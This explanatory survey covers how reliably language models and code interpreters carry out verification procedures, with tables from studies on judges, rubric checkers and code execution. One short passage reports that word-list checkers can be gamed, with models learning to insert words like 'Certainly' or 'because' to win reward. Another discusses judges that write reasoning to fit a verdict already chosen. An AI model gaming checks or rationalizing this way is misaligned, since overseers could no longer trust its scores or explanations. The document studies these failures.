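Arithmetic mistakes were the most common first error at every procedure length. As procedures got longer, models more often used the wrong earlier value, swapped two values or skipped a step. Many also stopped early. Accuracy fell when steps used values from further back. Panda and colleagues found an average drop of about 24 percentage points between the shortest and longest distances, although their appendix shows a smaller drop, from 32.4% to 22.1%, among outputs with visible intermediate values.

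A model could also do all the work correctly and still give the wrong answer. When Qwen3-14B got every visible step right, its final answer was right only 78% of the time.

Some of these failures have little to do with following steps. Long chains of multiplication produce enormous numbers, and accuracy was 35 points higher on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division. When every value stayed below 100, accuracy still fell from 59.6% on the shortest procedures to 33.6% on the longest, so length itself reduces accuracy, but by less than the main results suggest. The prompt was also ambiguous because it included instructions first to show all the intermediate steps and then to output only the final answer. Scoring counted the first answer a model gave, even if the steps came afterward.

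The average hides a wide range, from 1.5% for Mistral 7B to 60.0% for gpt-oss-120b, and Panda and colleagues tested no commercial frontier models. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, did, on a simpler task. The model receives a dictionary that gives each of many common words a number, then a list of words, and has to add up their numbers. Sinha and colleagues looked for the longest list that each model could add in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. Large models that answered without reasoning, such as DeepSeek-V3, could not get beyond six words. The reasoning models did far better:

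| Model | Longest list | Accuracy per step that this implies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

The last column assumes that steps fail independently and that any error makes the total wrong. All four models date from 2025, and the leading models of late 2026 are stronger. A current reasoning model should therefore have little trouble following the steps in order when a procedure is as short as Wang and colleagues' program.

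Realistic procedures are harder because their steps require judgment. SOP-Bench contains more than 2,000 tasks based on experts' written procedures in fields such as healthcare and logistics. According to *One Step at a Time* (2026), Claude 4 Opus completed 72.4% of these tasks, and with the same kind of agent, the newer Claude 4.5 Sonnet completed 63.3%. The tasks also require the model to use software tools, so not every failure is a failure to follow the procedure.

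When a model writes the procedure, as in ProgCo, it also has to put the steps in the right order. On *StepBench* (2026), GPT-5.6-sol restored the exact order of 86.8% of two-step procedures but 33.1% of those with nine or more steps. These scores understate its ability, because some steps can be swapped without harm.

Earlier models sometimes gave the right output without following the procedure. *Code Simulation Challenges for Large Language Models* (La Malfa, Weinhuber and colleagues, 2024) tested whether GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and several Llama models could trace short programs without running them. Accuracy fell as the programs grew longer and their loops more deeply nested. When asked to trace a sorting algorithm on 40 numbers, GPT-3.5 often stopped tracing and wrote out the sorted list, which the paper calls "lazy execution". If a judge skipped its steps in the same way and went straight to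 a verdict, its accuracy alone would not reveal it.

### How errors compound

If each step succeeds with probability p, steps fail independently and any error is fatal, then all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, five dependent steps all succeed 95% of the time, and 20 steps 82%. Solving for n gives the length at which the success rate falls to s:

n = ln s / ln p.

With 99% accuracy per step, a model has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. Raising the accuracy to 99.9% extends this to about 690 steps, so a small gain in accuracy per step allows much longer procedures.

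Real procedures depart from this formula because some errors don't change the final answer. In the five-step example, no later step uses S6, so a model could get step 4 wrong and still return 8. For seven of the ten models that Panda and colleagues checked step by step, 12% to 20% of examples had a right answer despite a wrong step. Even more harmless errors are possible in a verifier, because its verdict has only two possible values. A judge that mistakes a short phrase for a full sentence will often still decide correctly whether the phrase matches the gold answer.

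A model can also notice an error and correct it, but this was rare in Panda and colleagues' experiments. Some outputs contained several final answers, but accepting any correct answer, instead of grading only the first, raised average accuracy by just 0.03 points.

Errors also cluster. Sinha and colleagues ran their addition task over many turns and inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the more likely a model was to make another, even among models with more than 200 billion parameters. Qwen3 models with their thinking mode on were unaffected. For a given error rate, clustering means that fewer runs contain an error. Suppose a model makes an error on 1% of steps, so that 20-step runs contain 0.2 errors on average. Then 18% of runs contain at least one error if errors are independent, but only 5% do if errors come in groups of four.

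Compounding errors are probably a minor problem for Wang and colleagues' program. It checks a numerical answer in about six written lines, from identifying the answer's type to giving the final score. If the lines were independent and each had an accuracy of 98.6%, the program would reach its overall accuracy of 92%. But copying an answer out of a box is much easier than deciding whether two answers agree, so most of the errors probably come from the comparison, which would be just as hard in a shorter procedure.

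### Reasons written to fit a verdict

A judge can write every step correctly and still give a verdict that doesn't follow from them. On the five-step example above, Mistral 7B first answered 12, then worked through the steps correctly to reach 8, and then repeated 12 as its final result. That contradiction is visible in the output. It is harder to detect a judge that produces its verdict first and then writes steps to fit it, because those steps look the same as steps that led to the verdict.

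Checking whether the lines support the verdict therefore isn't enough. Zhang and colleagues had a second model flag explanations that contradicted the judge's verdict, failed to justify it or were too vague. This check would catch Mistral's mistake but not a fluent rationalization.

A better test is to change one of the lines and see whether the verdict changes. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) did this with 12 open models on four tasks. In one task, the model acts as a judge. It reads a student's answer to a chemistry question, marks six to eight rubric items true or false, and adds up their weights to give a grade. The researchers changed some of the marks and had the model give the grade again. Because the grade is a fixed sum, each edit has one right result. The other tasks were checking a claim through a list of sub-questions, checking a statement against a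 table, and predicting a program's output from a written trace.

The table shows results for three of the larger models. The first figure in each cell is how often the result followed from the model's own lines. The second is how often it followed both before and after the edit.

| Task | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading with a rubric | 85% → 75% | 70% → 64% | 83% → 70% |
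| Checking a claim | 85% → 50% | 81% → 59% | 45% → 10% |
| Predicting a program's output | 66% → 24% | 60% → 43% | 74% → 16% |

The drop is smallest for grading, where a model can hardly get the total without adding up the items, and larger where the model can reach an answer directly. Without any written structure, the models judged 82% of the claims correctly on average but got only 27% of the grades right. This pattern is a problem for verbal programs that compare short answers, because a judge can often determine whether two short answers match before it writes anything.

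Stronger instructions did not reliably help. Telling Qwen3-8B to treat the written lines as the ultimate truth raised its score after edits from 52% to 63% on grading but lowered it from 31% to 21% on claims. When software computed the result from the lines, the model only had to copy the edited lines into the software's input, and its score usually dropped by less than three points after edits.

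#### Running the test on a verbal program

Suppose a judge has written that the gold answer is 9.5 million, that the response gives 9,500,000, and that the two match. To test whether the judge uses the last line, a developer changes it to say that they don't match, deletes everything after it, and has the judge continue. If the judge uses the line, the score will be 0.0. The developer should also test correcting a wrong line, because Somov and colleagues found that models followed such edits less readily than edits that made a correct line wrong.

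The test needs two controls. Having the model continue from the unedited text shows how often the verdict changes by chance, and rewording the line without changing its meaning shows whether edits alter the verdict regardless of their meaning. Developers can't edit a half-finished output from many commercial models, but they can put the edited lines into a new prompt and ask only for the verdict.

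If the verdict stays the same, the judge may have ignored the line, or it may have compared the two numbers again. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, found signs that Olmo-3-7B, a small open model, recovers in a similar way when doing sums. Hiding a line that used a carried digit disrupted the sum little more than hiding a random line. Also hiding the preceding line, where the model had usually worked out the digit, disrupted it more than hiding a random pair of lines. A thorough test of a verbal program would therefore also change the copied answer to "9.5 billion" and remove the original response from the prompt.

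Overriding a false line may make a judge more accurate. But its written lines are then a poor guide to why it reached a verdict, and correcting one of them may not correct the verdict. The test is also less informative about models that reason before they answer, because such a model may reach a verdict before it writes the first visible line, and because Somov and colleagues turned off Qwen3's built-in reasoning for their experiments.

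#### Fixing the evidence before the verdict

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, changed the information given to the judge rather than the judge's own text. Five open judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters compared two summaries of a document. In most of the experiments, the summaries were paraphrases with the same content, but each had a label saying whether a language model or an older program had written it. The judges saw the same summaries twice, first with the labels swapped and then with the correct labels. With a plain prompt, they changed their verdicts in 76% to 85% of cases.

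Adding a list of criteria to the prompt hardly helped, at 76% to 82%. In a separate test, padding one summary with redundant text shifted verdicts toward it more with the criteria (9 to 14 percentage points) than with the plain prompt (4 to 11). The criteria prompt, as printed, has the judge give its verdict before its explanation, so this result is weak evidence about procedures that put the steps first.

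Another prompt had the judge first write notes on each criterion, with quotations from the texts. The judge could not change the notes afterward and scored the summaries from them alone. Only 5% to 22% of verdicts changed when the labels changed, and padding made a difference of at most two points. Tapwal and colleagues report no confidence intervals and tested only small models, but the method is easy to copy. In a verbal program, one call would write the lines and a second would give the verdict from those lines alone.

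### Giving each step only what it needs

Restricting what a judge can use also helps when it checks a long argument. *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ling, Fang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Natural Program, a format in which the model solving a problem first writes the facts in the question as a numbered list. Each step of its solution then cites the facts and earlier steps it relies on, as in "#5 (by #1 #4)". To verify a step, a model receives only that step and the statements it cites. The solution passes only if every step does.

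Ling and colleagues tested this with GPT-3.5-turbo on 600 solutions from six benchmarks, half of them valid and half faulty.

| What the verifier sees | Valid solutions accepted | Faulty solutions rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole solution at once | 97% | 7% | 52% |
| One step, with all the facts and earlier steps | 66% | 48% | 57% |
| One step, with only the statements it cites | 85% | 54% | 69% |
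| The same, without a worked example in the prompt | 75% | 31% | 53% |

The verifier accepted almost every solution when it was given the whole solution. Removing irrelevant statements raised accuracy from 57% to 69%. The worked example mattered at least as much, since accuracy was only 53% without it. The method brought no improvement on one benchmark, which requires joining the last letters of a series of words. Ling and colleagues suggest this is because each step there depends on all the earlier ones.

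Ling and colleagues also used the verifier to discard faulty solutions before voting on the final answer. This slightly lowered final-answer accuracy, because some discarded solutions had reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. One of these correctly computed April's rainfall but cited only one of the two facts it needed. Rejecting it makes sense when checking reasoning, but counts as a false rejection when checking only final answers.

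The comparison step in Wang and colleagues' program needs only the question, the gold answer and the response's final answer. If the judge also sees the response's reasoning, it might be persuaded to accept a wrong answer. Running the comparison in a separate call would keep the reasoning from the judge, but the judge would also not see anything the extraction missed, such as a unit written outside the box.

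### Keeping the control flow in software

A judge can't skip a step or take the wrong branch if code controls which step comes next. *Verbalized Algorithms* (Lall, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) keeps the loops and branches of a standard algorithm in code and replaces only its smallest operation with a question to a model. To find the largest number in a list, the software pairs the numbers off and prompts the model with "Is X larger than Y?" for each pair. The larger number from each pair goes through to the next round. A list of 1,000 numbers takes 999 questions in ten rounds.

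Lall and colleagues used Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 32 billion parameters. The smallest model often failed to find the largest of 100 numbers when the whole list was in one prompt. With the tournament, the models made almost no errors even on lists of 1,000 numbers. They also used the models to sort lists of 100 items, such as product reviews by rating. On three of four datasets, a 4-billion-parameter model that compared pairs did better than a 32-billion-parameter model that scored each item separately. The two did about equally well on the fourth.

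The algorithm's guarantees hold only if the model's answers are right. One common cause of wrong answers is that a model favors whichever item comes first, or tends to say yes. Lall and colleagues reduce this bias by asking each question in both orders. If p₁₂ is the probability that the model says X is larger, and p₂₁ the probability that it says Y is larger when the two are swapped, the combined probability for X is

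(p₁₂ + 1 − p₂₁) / 2.

With p₁₂ = 0.9 and p₂₁ = 0.4, this gives 0.75. Whether two answers mean the same thing shouldn't depend on their order, so a verifier can average the two probabilities of "yes". Both methods double the number of questions.

Wang and colleagues' program would be easy to split up like this. The developer can store each gold answer's type in advance, a regular expression can find the boxed answer, and code can compare option letters and assign the score. The model would only have to decide whether two numbers, phrases or sentences agree. This would remove the conflicting rows in the score table and prevent the final score from contradicting the comparison. But the remaining question is close to the plain yes-or-no prompt, which led to many false acceptances, so it would still need clear criteria, and the model might need to reason before answering.

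### Repeating and voting

Running the judge several times and taking the majority verdict removes errors that occur at random. If a verifier with 92% accuracy erred independently on each run, the majority of five runs would be right 99.5% of the time. The five runs would also disagree often. The chance of five identical verdicts would be

0.92⁵ + 0.08⁵ ≈ 66%.

Wang and colleagues observed 92.3%. Their judge therefore tended to make the same errors on the same items in every run, and a vote can't correct those errors.

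The published figures also imply that voting could raise accuracy from 91.9% to 95.0% at most, if the published accuracy is an average over the five runs. The five verdicts differed on only 7.7% of items. Voting helps most if each of those items was wrong in exactly two of the five runs, because the majority is then always right. This would remove errors equal to 0.4 × 7.7%, or about 3.1% of all verdicts. Voting would lower accuracy on items that were wrong in three or four runs.

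Verdicts from the yes-or-no prompt differed on 21.4% of items, and the same calculation gives a maximum accuracy of 87.7% with five votes. That is still lower than the accuracy of a single run of the verbal program, so the program's advantage on these pairs can't come only from smoothing out random variation.

Ling and colleagues saw a similar limit when they checked each step repeatedly and took the majority verdict. On a set of simple addition and subtraction problems, going from one vote to ten raised the share of valid solutions accepted from 86% to 92%, but it raised the share of faulty solutions rejected only from 38% to 40%. Sinha and colleagues also found that majority voting barely increased the number of steps a model could complete.

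Votes from different judges help more if the judges make different errors, but different judges may make the same ones. Rao and Callison-Burch compared language models with a cheaper, faster kind of judge, and their title describes them as "wrong in the same places". Before paying for a second judge, a developer can run both on a few hundred labelled items and count how many of the first judge's errors the second one avoids.

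## The same procedure run by a model and by an interpreter

An interpreter never skips a step or loses track of a value, so running a procedure as software should prevent the execution errors that models make. Programs usually beat prose reasoning on computing tasks, but the standard comparison changes both what runs the procedure and the language it is written in. Tong and colleagues measured the effect of each change separately.

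### Prose, simulated code and real code

Tong and colleagues used 40 computing tasks, including arithmetic, sorting, shortest paths and the travelling salesman problem. Six models (GPT-4o-mini, Codestral, Mixtral 8x22B, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash) attempted 1,113 problems three times with each of three methods. In the first, the model reasoned in prose and was not allowed to write code. In the second, it wrote a Python program and then worked through it in its own output. In the third, a Python interpreter ran that same program.

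| Procedure | Executor | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | The model | 17.21% |
| Python program | The model | 17.37% |
| The same Python program | Python interpreter | 48.84% |

When the model ran the procedure itself, writing it in code instead of prose made almost no difference (95% confidence interval −0.30 to +0.61 points). Running it in the interpreter instead added 31.47 points (interval 29.20 to 33.71), and every model gained at least 23 points.

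All three routes scored zero on 106 of the problems, including sorting and scheduling problems. Python can sort a list, so the cause was probably the wording of the tasks or the required answer format. These problems lower all three averages but don't change the ranking of the routes.

In 2022, Gao and colleagues had Codex state the results of its own Python programs on GSM8K. It scored 23.2%, compared with 72.0% when an interpreter ran the programs and 65.6% when Codex reasoned in prose. But the examples in the prompt apparently went straight from the program to the final answer, which gave Codex no room to work through the code line by line.

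The interpreter's advantage may be smaller with newer models. On a subset of 350 problems, GPT-5.4 scored 42.6% with prose, 41.4% with simulated code and 54.0% with the interpreter. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 52.7%, 73.4% and 77.5%, but these percentages cover only 330, 158 and 138 answers, apparently because the other outputs contained no usable answer. If those outputs counted as failures, prose would come first at 50% and the interpreter last at 31%, so the Opus results don't show which method is best.

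### The decision-theoretic argument

Tong and colleagues explain these results with two arguments from statistical decision theory, which compares methods by their expected error. One is about the executor. Let c be the chance that a generated program gives the right answer when Python runs it. Let m be the chance that the model gets the wrong answer from a right program, and r the chance that it gets the right answer despite a wrong program. The interpreter's advantage in accuracy is then

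c × m − (1 − c) × r.

The model can only come out ahead if it rescues many wrong programs. It rarely did:

| | Python right | Python wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation right | 15.76% | 1.61% |
| Simulation wrong | 33.08% | 49.55% |

This argument assumes only that each problem has one checkable answer, that both executors receive the same program, and that the interpreter is deterministic. The 1.61% is an upper limit on genuine rescues, because a model can also ignore its program and answer the question directly.

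The other argument is about language, and it assumes much more. Tong and colleagues treat a written solution as a core, which determines the answer, plus surface detail such as variable names or phrasing. They assume that prose and code contain the same core, that surface detail carries no information about the answer, and that prose has all the surface variation of code plus some of its own. They also assume that a linear formula predicts the answer from the solution and that the error is squared. The expected error is then

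error from the core + vᵀΣv,

where v holds the weights that the formula gives to surface details and Σ is their covariance. Prose has the larger Σ, so code is never worse, whatever the weights. If the formula ignores surface detail, v is zero and the two are equal.

The conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption that prose is code with extra noise, which implies that the two share all the relevant information. That may not always hold in verification. A program that finds a shortest path can contain everything relevant in a prose description of the method, but a program that judges whether a letter is polite will almost certainly leave something out. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that the theory may fail when code omits relevant information.

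They also tested the shared core by translating programs back into prose and giving a model the result along with the question. In the main test, the translations helped about as much as prose reasoning written from scratch. But in a follow-up with Claude Haiku 4.5, they scored 4.5 to 13.3 points lower under every version of the translation prompt. Either the programs lacked something useful or the translation left it out. The similar results from the first two routes are better evidence that the language made little difference on these tasks.

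### Two factors in a check

The same reasoning gives a simple account of any check:

chance of success = chance that the procedure is right × chance that the executor carries it out correctly.

A procedure is right for a given response if executing it perfectly would produce the right verdict. In Tong and colleagues' experiment, the Python programs were right in 48.8% of cases. The models executed about 32% of those correctly (15.76 / 48.84), and the interpreter practically 100%. This calculation leaves out right answers reached by accident, which were rare in the experiment but are more common in verification, where there are only two possible verdicts.

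An interpreter follows a procedure more reliably than a model does, but it doesn't make the procedure itself more accurate, and it can only run what someone can write as code. Code is therefore the better choice for a step if it is right more often than a prose instruction is both right and correctly followed. Suppose a word-counting function is right for 97% of responses and mishandles headings or hyphens in the rest. A prose instruction to count the words might be right for 99%, but if the model counts correctly only 80% of the time, it succeeds in about 79% of cases. For politeness, a list of rude words might give the right verdict 70% of the time, while a prose criterion that is right 95% of the time and correctly applied 95% of the time succeeds in about 90% of cases. These figures are invented, but the contrast is realistic.

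Failures in the first factor are hard to notice. Among the programs that failed in Tong and colleagues' experiment, 70% ran normally and returned a wrong answer, while the other 30% stopped with an error or ran out of time. A faulty code-based checker will usually still return a verdict, and will return the same wrong one every time.

The second factor can improve with training. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) trained models on prose explanations of real program runs, then used reinforcement learning to improve their output predictions. The models learned to simulate programs, including their own, step by step, and could use these simulations to choose among several solutions.

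A verifier would probably gain less than 31 points from an interpreter, because Tong and colleagues' tasks involve long calculations, whereas a verbal program like Wang and colleagues' takes only a few short steps. The result applies to the parts of a check that are computing tasks, such as counting, adding, sorting and converting units. It applies much less to judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, because there is no exact program for an interpreter to run. ProgCo's gains with access to Python were modest and came mostly on things like word counts, which fits this view.

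### Pseudocode and code fail differently

A model that runs pseudocode can sometimes make up for a mistake in the procedure. *DUET* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses this in a system that predicts what a correct program should output, given only a problem description and an input. The system writes Python and runs it, has a model work through pseudocode for the same problem, and takes a vote over the results. The main experiments used GPT-4 Turbo from April 2024, a much weaker model than those of late 2026.

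Han and colleagues divided the problems by whether the generated Python was right on every test input. The table shows the percentage of outputs that each method predicted correctly.

| Method | Python right on every input | Python wrong on at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreter runs the Python | 100 | 39.4 |
| Model runs pseudocode | 86.7 | 53.9 |
| Both, by vote | 97.3 | 51.1 |

The model's execution errors lowered its score by 13 points when the code was right, but the pseudocode did better by about the same amount when the code was wrong. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain, because no division of the problems into these two groups reproduces all three methods' overall scores on the same set.

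In one of the paper's examples, the task is to find the fewest digits to delete from 2245047 to make it divisible by 25. The pseudocode was right, but the model incorrectly stated that the number has two zeros instead of one and concluded that no deletions were needed. The Python version gave the correct answer of two deletions, which leave 22450.

The opposite failure occurs in a task that involves rearranging a list into the smallest possible order by swapping certain pairs of numbers. The Python program sorted the numbers but not the positions it put them back into. The pseudocode didn't explicitly include that step either, but the model inferred that it was necessary and predicted the right output. An interpreter can't add a missing step because it runs only what the program contains.

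Han and colleagues also compared combinations of methods on a larger set of 442 problems:

| Source of the votes | Correct outputs |
|---|---|
| Model predicts the output without a procedure | 74.2% |
| Model runs code | 72.2% |
| Model runs pseudocode | 74.1% |
| Interpreter runs code | 75.5% |
| Model runs code, and model runs pseudocode | 73.6% |
| Interpreter runs code, and model runs code | 77.4% |
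| Interpreter runs code, and model runs pseudocode | 80.8% |

The best combination beat code alone by about five points. The headline improvement of 13.6 points compares the system with single answers from GPT-4 Turbo, without voting. The full system uses twenty votes and the single methods use ten, but the extra votes can't explain the whole gain. Combining two sets of votes from the model did no better than using one set, while combinations that included an interpreter did improve on a single set. The model and the interpreter make different errors, so correct votes from one can outvote some of the other's errors.

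The interpreter was only about three points better than the model at running code here, compared with 31 in Tong and colleagues' experiment. One likely reason for the difference is the length of the calculations. Han and colleagues found that model-run pseudocode often did better than real code up to about 100 execution steps and got worse after that. Having the model run pseudocode did no better than having it predict the output directly.

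Another of their experiments is closer to verification. Llama 3.1 8B wrote 20 candidate programs for each of 554 easy programming problems, and the system picked one by comparing the candidates' outputs with predicted outputs. A candidate picked at random was right 33.9% of the time. Using the model's direct predictions raised this to 54.2%, pseudocode to 55.9%, and pseudocode combined with code to 57.4%. Predictions from generated code alone reached only 48.6%. Han and colleagues suspect this is because the same model wrote both the candidates and the code that checked them. If the model misunderstands a problem the same way both times, the wrong answer passes. An interpreter can't catch this error because it runs the code as written.

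### Concepts that are hard to write as code

Bongard problems are visual puzzles from 1970, each with six pictures that follow a rule and six that don't. Langenfeld, Beger and colleagues (2026), in *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning*, gave models the rule and five pictures from each side, and had them classify the remaining two. The models either reasoned in prose or wrote Python programs to classify the pictures. A third method used programs when they fitted at least 90% of the example pictures, and otherwise fell back on prose. These are the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025:

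| Kind of rule | Prose | Code | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | 90.4% | 85.8% | 91.9% |
| Sameness | 84.5% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| Spatial | 74.4% | 79.2% | 81.5% |
| Number | 87.8% | 75.6% | 83.3% |
| Size | 97.2% | 93.1% | 95.8% |
| All problems | 83.5% | 82.1% | 86.5% |

Langenfeld and colleagues conclude that prose is better for concepts and code for exact calculations. The results support this for concepts, sameness and spatial rules, but prose also did better on number and size, which sound like the most exact categories. They attribute the number result to the fact that a program must first divide each picture into the right parts, which differ from one problem to the next. Python can easily count the items in a list, but making the list can be hard.

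The value of code also depended on the model's ability to write it. With GPT-4o, prose was better in all five categories.

Some of the rules need a numerical threshold. To separate elongated shapes from compact ones, a program can calculate how close each shape is to a circle, but someone has to decide where "elongated" begins. Langenfeld and colleagues had the model suggest a range, then used an optimizer to find the value that best fitted the example pictures. A verifier's author could set thresholds the same way, using labelled responses.

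Similar problems arise with text. *ExecRubrics* (Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein, 2026) had models translate criteria such as cogency and emotional appeal into Python functions. GPT-5.5's version relied heavily on word lists, with "because" and "evidence" as signs of a premise and "therefore" as a sign of a conclusion. The scores were used to pick the better of two responses, a task where guessing would be right about half the time.

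| Method | HealthBench (medical answers) | ArgQuality (arguments) | HelpSteer (general helpfulness) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose criteria, judged by Qwen3-30B | 52% | 76% | 62% |
| Best generated code | 53% | 91% | 75% |
| GPT-5.5 choosing directly | 64% | 90% | 79% |

The code did surprisingly well on arguments, but the comparison favored it. Each figure for code comes from the best of nine versions, which ranged from 67% to 91% on arguments. The prose criteria were also applied by a weak judge that could only answer yes or no, which produced many ties. When the smaller Qwen3-14B rated each criterion from 1 to 10 instead, the same prose criteria reached 90% on arguments. On medical answers, where accuracy matters more than the style of argument, the code was barely better than guessing.

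Word lists are also easy to game. A model in training could learn to add "because" and "therefore" to bad arguments, much as Egashira and colleagues' models learned to add "Certainly" to their solutions. Dhole and colleagues warn of this risk but do not test it.

### Exactly three bullet points, all polite

Many checks contain both kinds of step. Suppose a company wants to verify that a reply to a customer consists of "exactly three bullet points, all polite". The count is computable and the politeness is semantic, so the check can look like this:

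```python
import re

BULLET = re.compile(r"^[ \t]*[-*•][ \t]+(.*\S)", re.MULTILINE)

def check(response, is_polite):
    points = BULLET.findall(response)
    return len(points) == 3 and all(is_polite(p) for p in points)
```

The regular expression finds the bullet points, and Python counts them. If the count is wrong, Python rejects the response without calling a language model. The function `is_polite` sends one bullet point to the model with a criterion in prose, such as "A plain statement of fact counts as polite. Sarcasm, insults and condescension do not."

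Suppose the reply is:

- Your parcel left on Monday.
- You can follow it with the link below.
- Please try reading the instructions this time.

The code finds three bullet points. The model should accept the first two and reject the third, so the verdict is "incorrect". A word-list check for "please" or "thank you" would get all three wrong, because only the third, which is rude, contains either phrase.

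The computable part can still fail if the procedure is wrong. This regular expression misses numbered lists and captures only the first line of each bullet point, so the politeness check would miss an insult on the second line. The author has to decide whether an indented sub-point counts and whether an introductory sentence is allowed. An interpreter will apply these decisions reliably even if they are bad.

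A current model would almost always count three bullet points correctly, so code adds little accuracy. Code would help more with checking a 300-word limit. It doesn't help with the semantic part, which is judging whether each bullet point is polite. If the model recognizes a polite bullet point 97% of the time and its errors are independent, a correct response passes all three judgments only 91% of the time.

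*Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* tested this kind of split on 820 pieces of writing, with constraints such as word counts, keywords, tone and topic. GPT-4.1 first broke each instruction into separate constraints. F1 rose from 84.0% when it judged all of them itself to 94.8% when it wrote code for the computable ones. False acceptances fell from 81 to 23, and false rejections from 49 to 18. Part of the gain came from word counts, which GPT-4.1 tended to estimate instead of counting when it judged them itself.

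In all 23 remaining false acceptances, GPT-4.1 changed the text while copying it into the checker, and the changed version satisfied the instruction. The bullet-point example prevents this error because software passes the original response straight to the function.

A model can misjudge which constraints are computable. GPT-4o-mini misclassified at least one constraint in 508 of the 820 cases. It sometimes checked a text's topic by searching for a single word, such as "education". Its F1 was 37.3% with the split and 66.6% when it judged the whole text. For a check that will run many times, a person can make the split once and avoid this problem.

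Code alone would leave a large part of many checks undone. *VerIF* (2025) also combines code checks with a model's judgment, and about 78% of the constraints in its training data needed the model. Models trained with only the code checks did much worse than those trained with both.

The split can also happen automatically while a program runs. In *Chain of Code* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2023), a model wrote programs that could include undefined functions such as `is_sarcastic(sentence)`. Python ran each line it could, and the model supplied the result of any line that caused an error. On 23 difficult reasoning tasks, with OpenAI's text-davinci-003, this method scored 84%. Python alone scored 48%, because many of the programs contained lines it couldn't run. The model alone scored 57%, or 63% when it wrote down the variables after each line.

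This method passes a line to the model only if Python fails to run it. If `is_polite` is already defined as a search for rude words, Python will run it without error, and the model will never receive the sentence. A developer who wants the model's judgment on politeness has to leave that function undefined or make it call the model.

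## Model judgments and code checkers on the same outputs

When code and a model check the same responses, every disagreement means one of them is wrong, so reviewing the disagreements shows how each tends to fail. *VAmoS Part Deux* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) provides an unusually close comparison, using telephone calls to AI agents on an energy company's billing line. A simulated customer makes two to four requests per call, and the agent uses software tools to look up records, take payments and change settings. A verifier then decides whether the agent said and did the right things.

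### Telephone calls checked twice

Some of the checks cover the tool records, such as whether the agent made exactly the expected account changes in the right order. Others cover what the agent said, such as whether it stated the amount due. Speech is harder to check with code because an agent can say "sixty-five fifty-two" or "sixty-five dollars and fifty-two cents" for the same payment.

The code verifier extracted spoken figures with regular expressions and a number parser. For each check, the model verifier received the expected value, the tolerance, the topic and the part of the call to search, and it returned a verdict with supporting evidence. This gave the model more guidance than a bare question, but it was not a verbal program because the criteria had no ordered steps or branches.

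In September 2026, Meyer and colleagues ran both kinds of verifier on the same 744 checks from 97 calls. GPT-5.6 Terra agreed with the code on 737 checks and GPT-5.6 Luna on 736. In the 15 disagreements, the model was right 7 times and the code 8. All the code's errors came from parsing speech, such as misreading spoken postal codes and confusing the number of instalments with the length of the plan in months. The models overlooked a clause, missed that an agent had disabled a setting and then enabled it again, and gave a verdict that contradicted the evidence they had just quoted.

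In the published counts, all of the code checker's errors involved speech, so the model must have been wrong whenever the two disagreed about tool records.

| What the check reads | Checks | Disagreements, both models | Code wrong | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool records and the order of turns | 282 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Speech | 462 | 10 | 7 | 3 |

If code had checked the records and a model had checked the speech, only three of these 15 errors would have remained. The comparison can't detect cases where both verifiers were wrong, so the 99% agreement rate is not a measure of accuracy.

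The wording of the checks seems to have mattered more than the choice between code and model. A judge that received its requirements as prose assertions agreed with the code on 76 of 88 whole calls. With explicit checks, each model agreed with the code on 85. But Meyer and colleagues also changed how they presented the evidence, which may explain some of the improvement.

### Matching mathematical answers

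In mathematics, the verifier usually has a gold answer and only has to judge whether the response's answer is equivalent. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared three popular rule-based verifiers with model judges on responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. GPT-4o provided the correctness labels by following four short steps: review the question, compare the answers, explain, and decide. On 1,000 examples, its labels matched those of two human annotators with an F1 of 98%.

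The rules almost never accepted a wrong answer, with a precision of at least 98% on every dataset, but their recall was weaker because they rejected some correct answers. The last dataset below covers general science, and the others cover mathematics.

| Rule-based verifier | Math | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | WebInstruct-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 35% |
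| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 58% |
| Math-Verify | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 47% |

Verl mostly compares strings, while the other two also interpret mathematical notation. Rules can still reject 45° when the gold answer is π/4, or a formula written out in full when the gold answer uses the symbol for combinations. Recall was lower on responses from stronger models, which Huang, Zeng and colleagues attribute to complex questions that only those models can solve. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) reports that Math-Verify can fail on problems with several answers, and that parsing a gold answer can change the expression.

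Each model judge's prompt depended on its training. General-purpose models were asked only whether the two answers were mathematically equivalent, without seeing the original problem. Models fine-tuned for verification received the problem and four steps much like GPT-4o's. The table averages the published figures over the four mathematical datasets. In the last column, the model evaluates only the responses that Math-Verify rejects.

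| Verifier | Prompt | Precision | Recall | Recall after Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | None | 99.5% | 92.9% | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Bare question | 99.2% | 92.6% | 95.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Bare question | 97.5% | 76.1% | 95.7% |
| The same 1.5B model, fine-tuned | Problem and four steps | 97.9% | 90.6% | 96.8% |
| general-verifier, 1.5B, fine-tuned | Problem and four steps | 99.1% | 97.2% | 98.8% |

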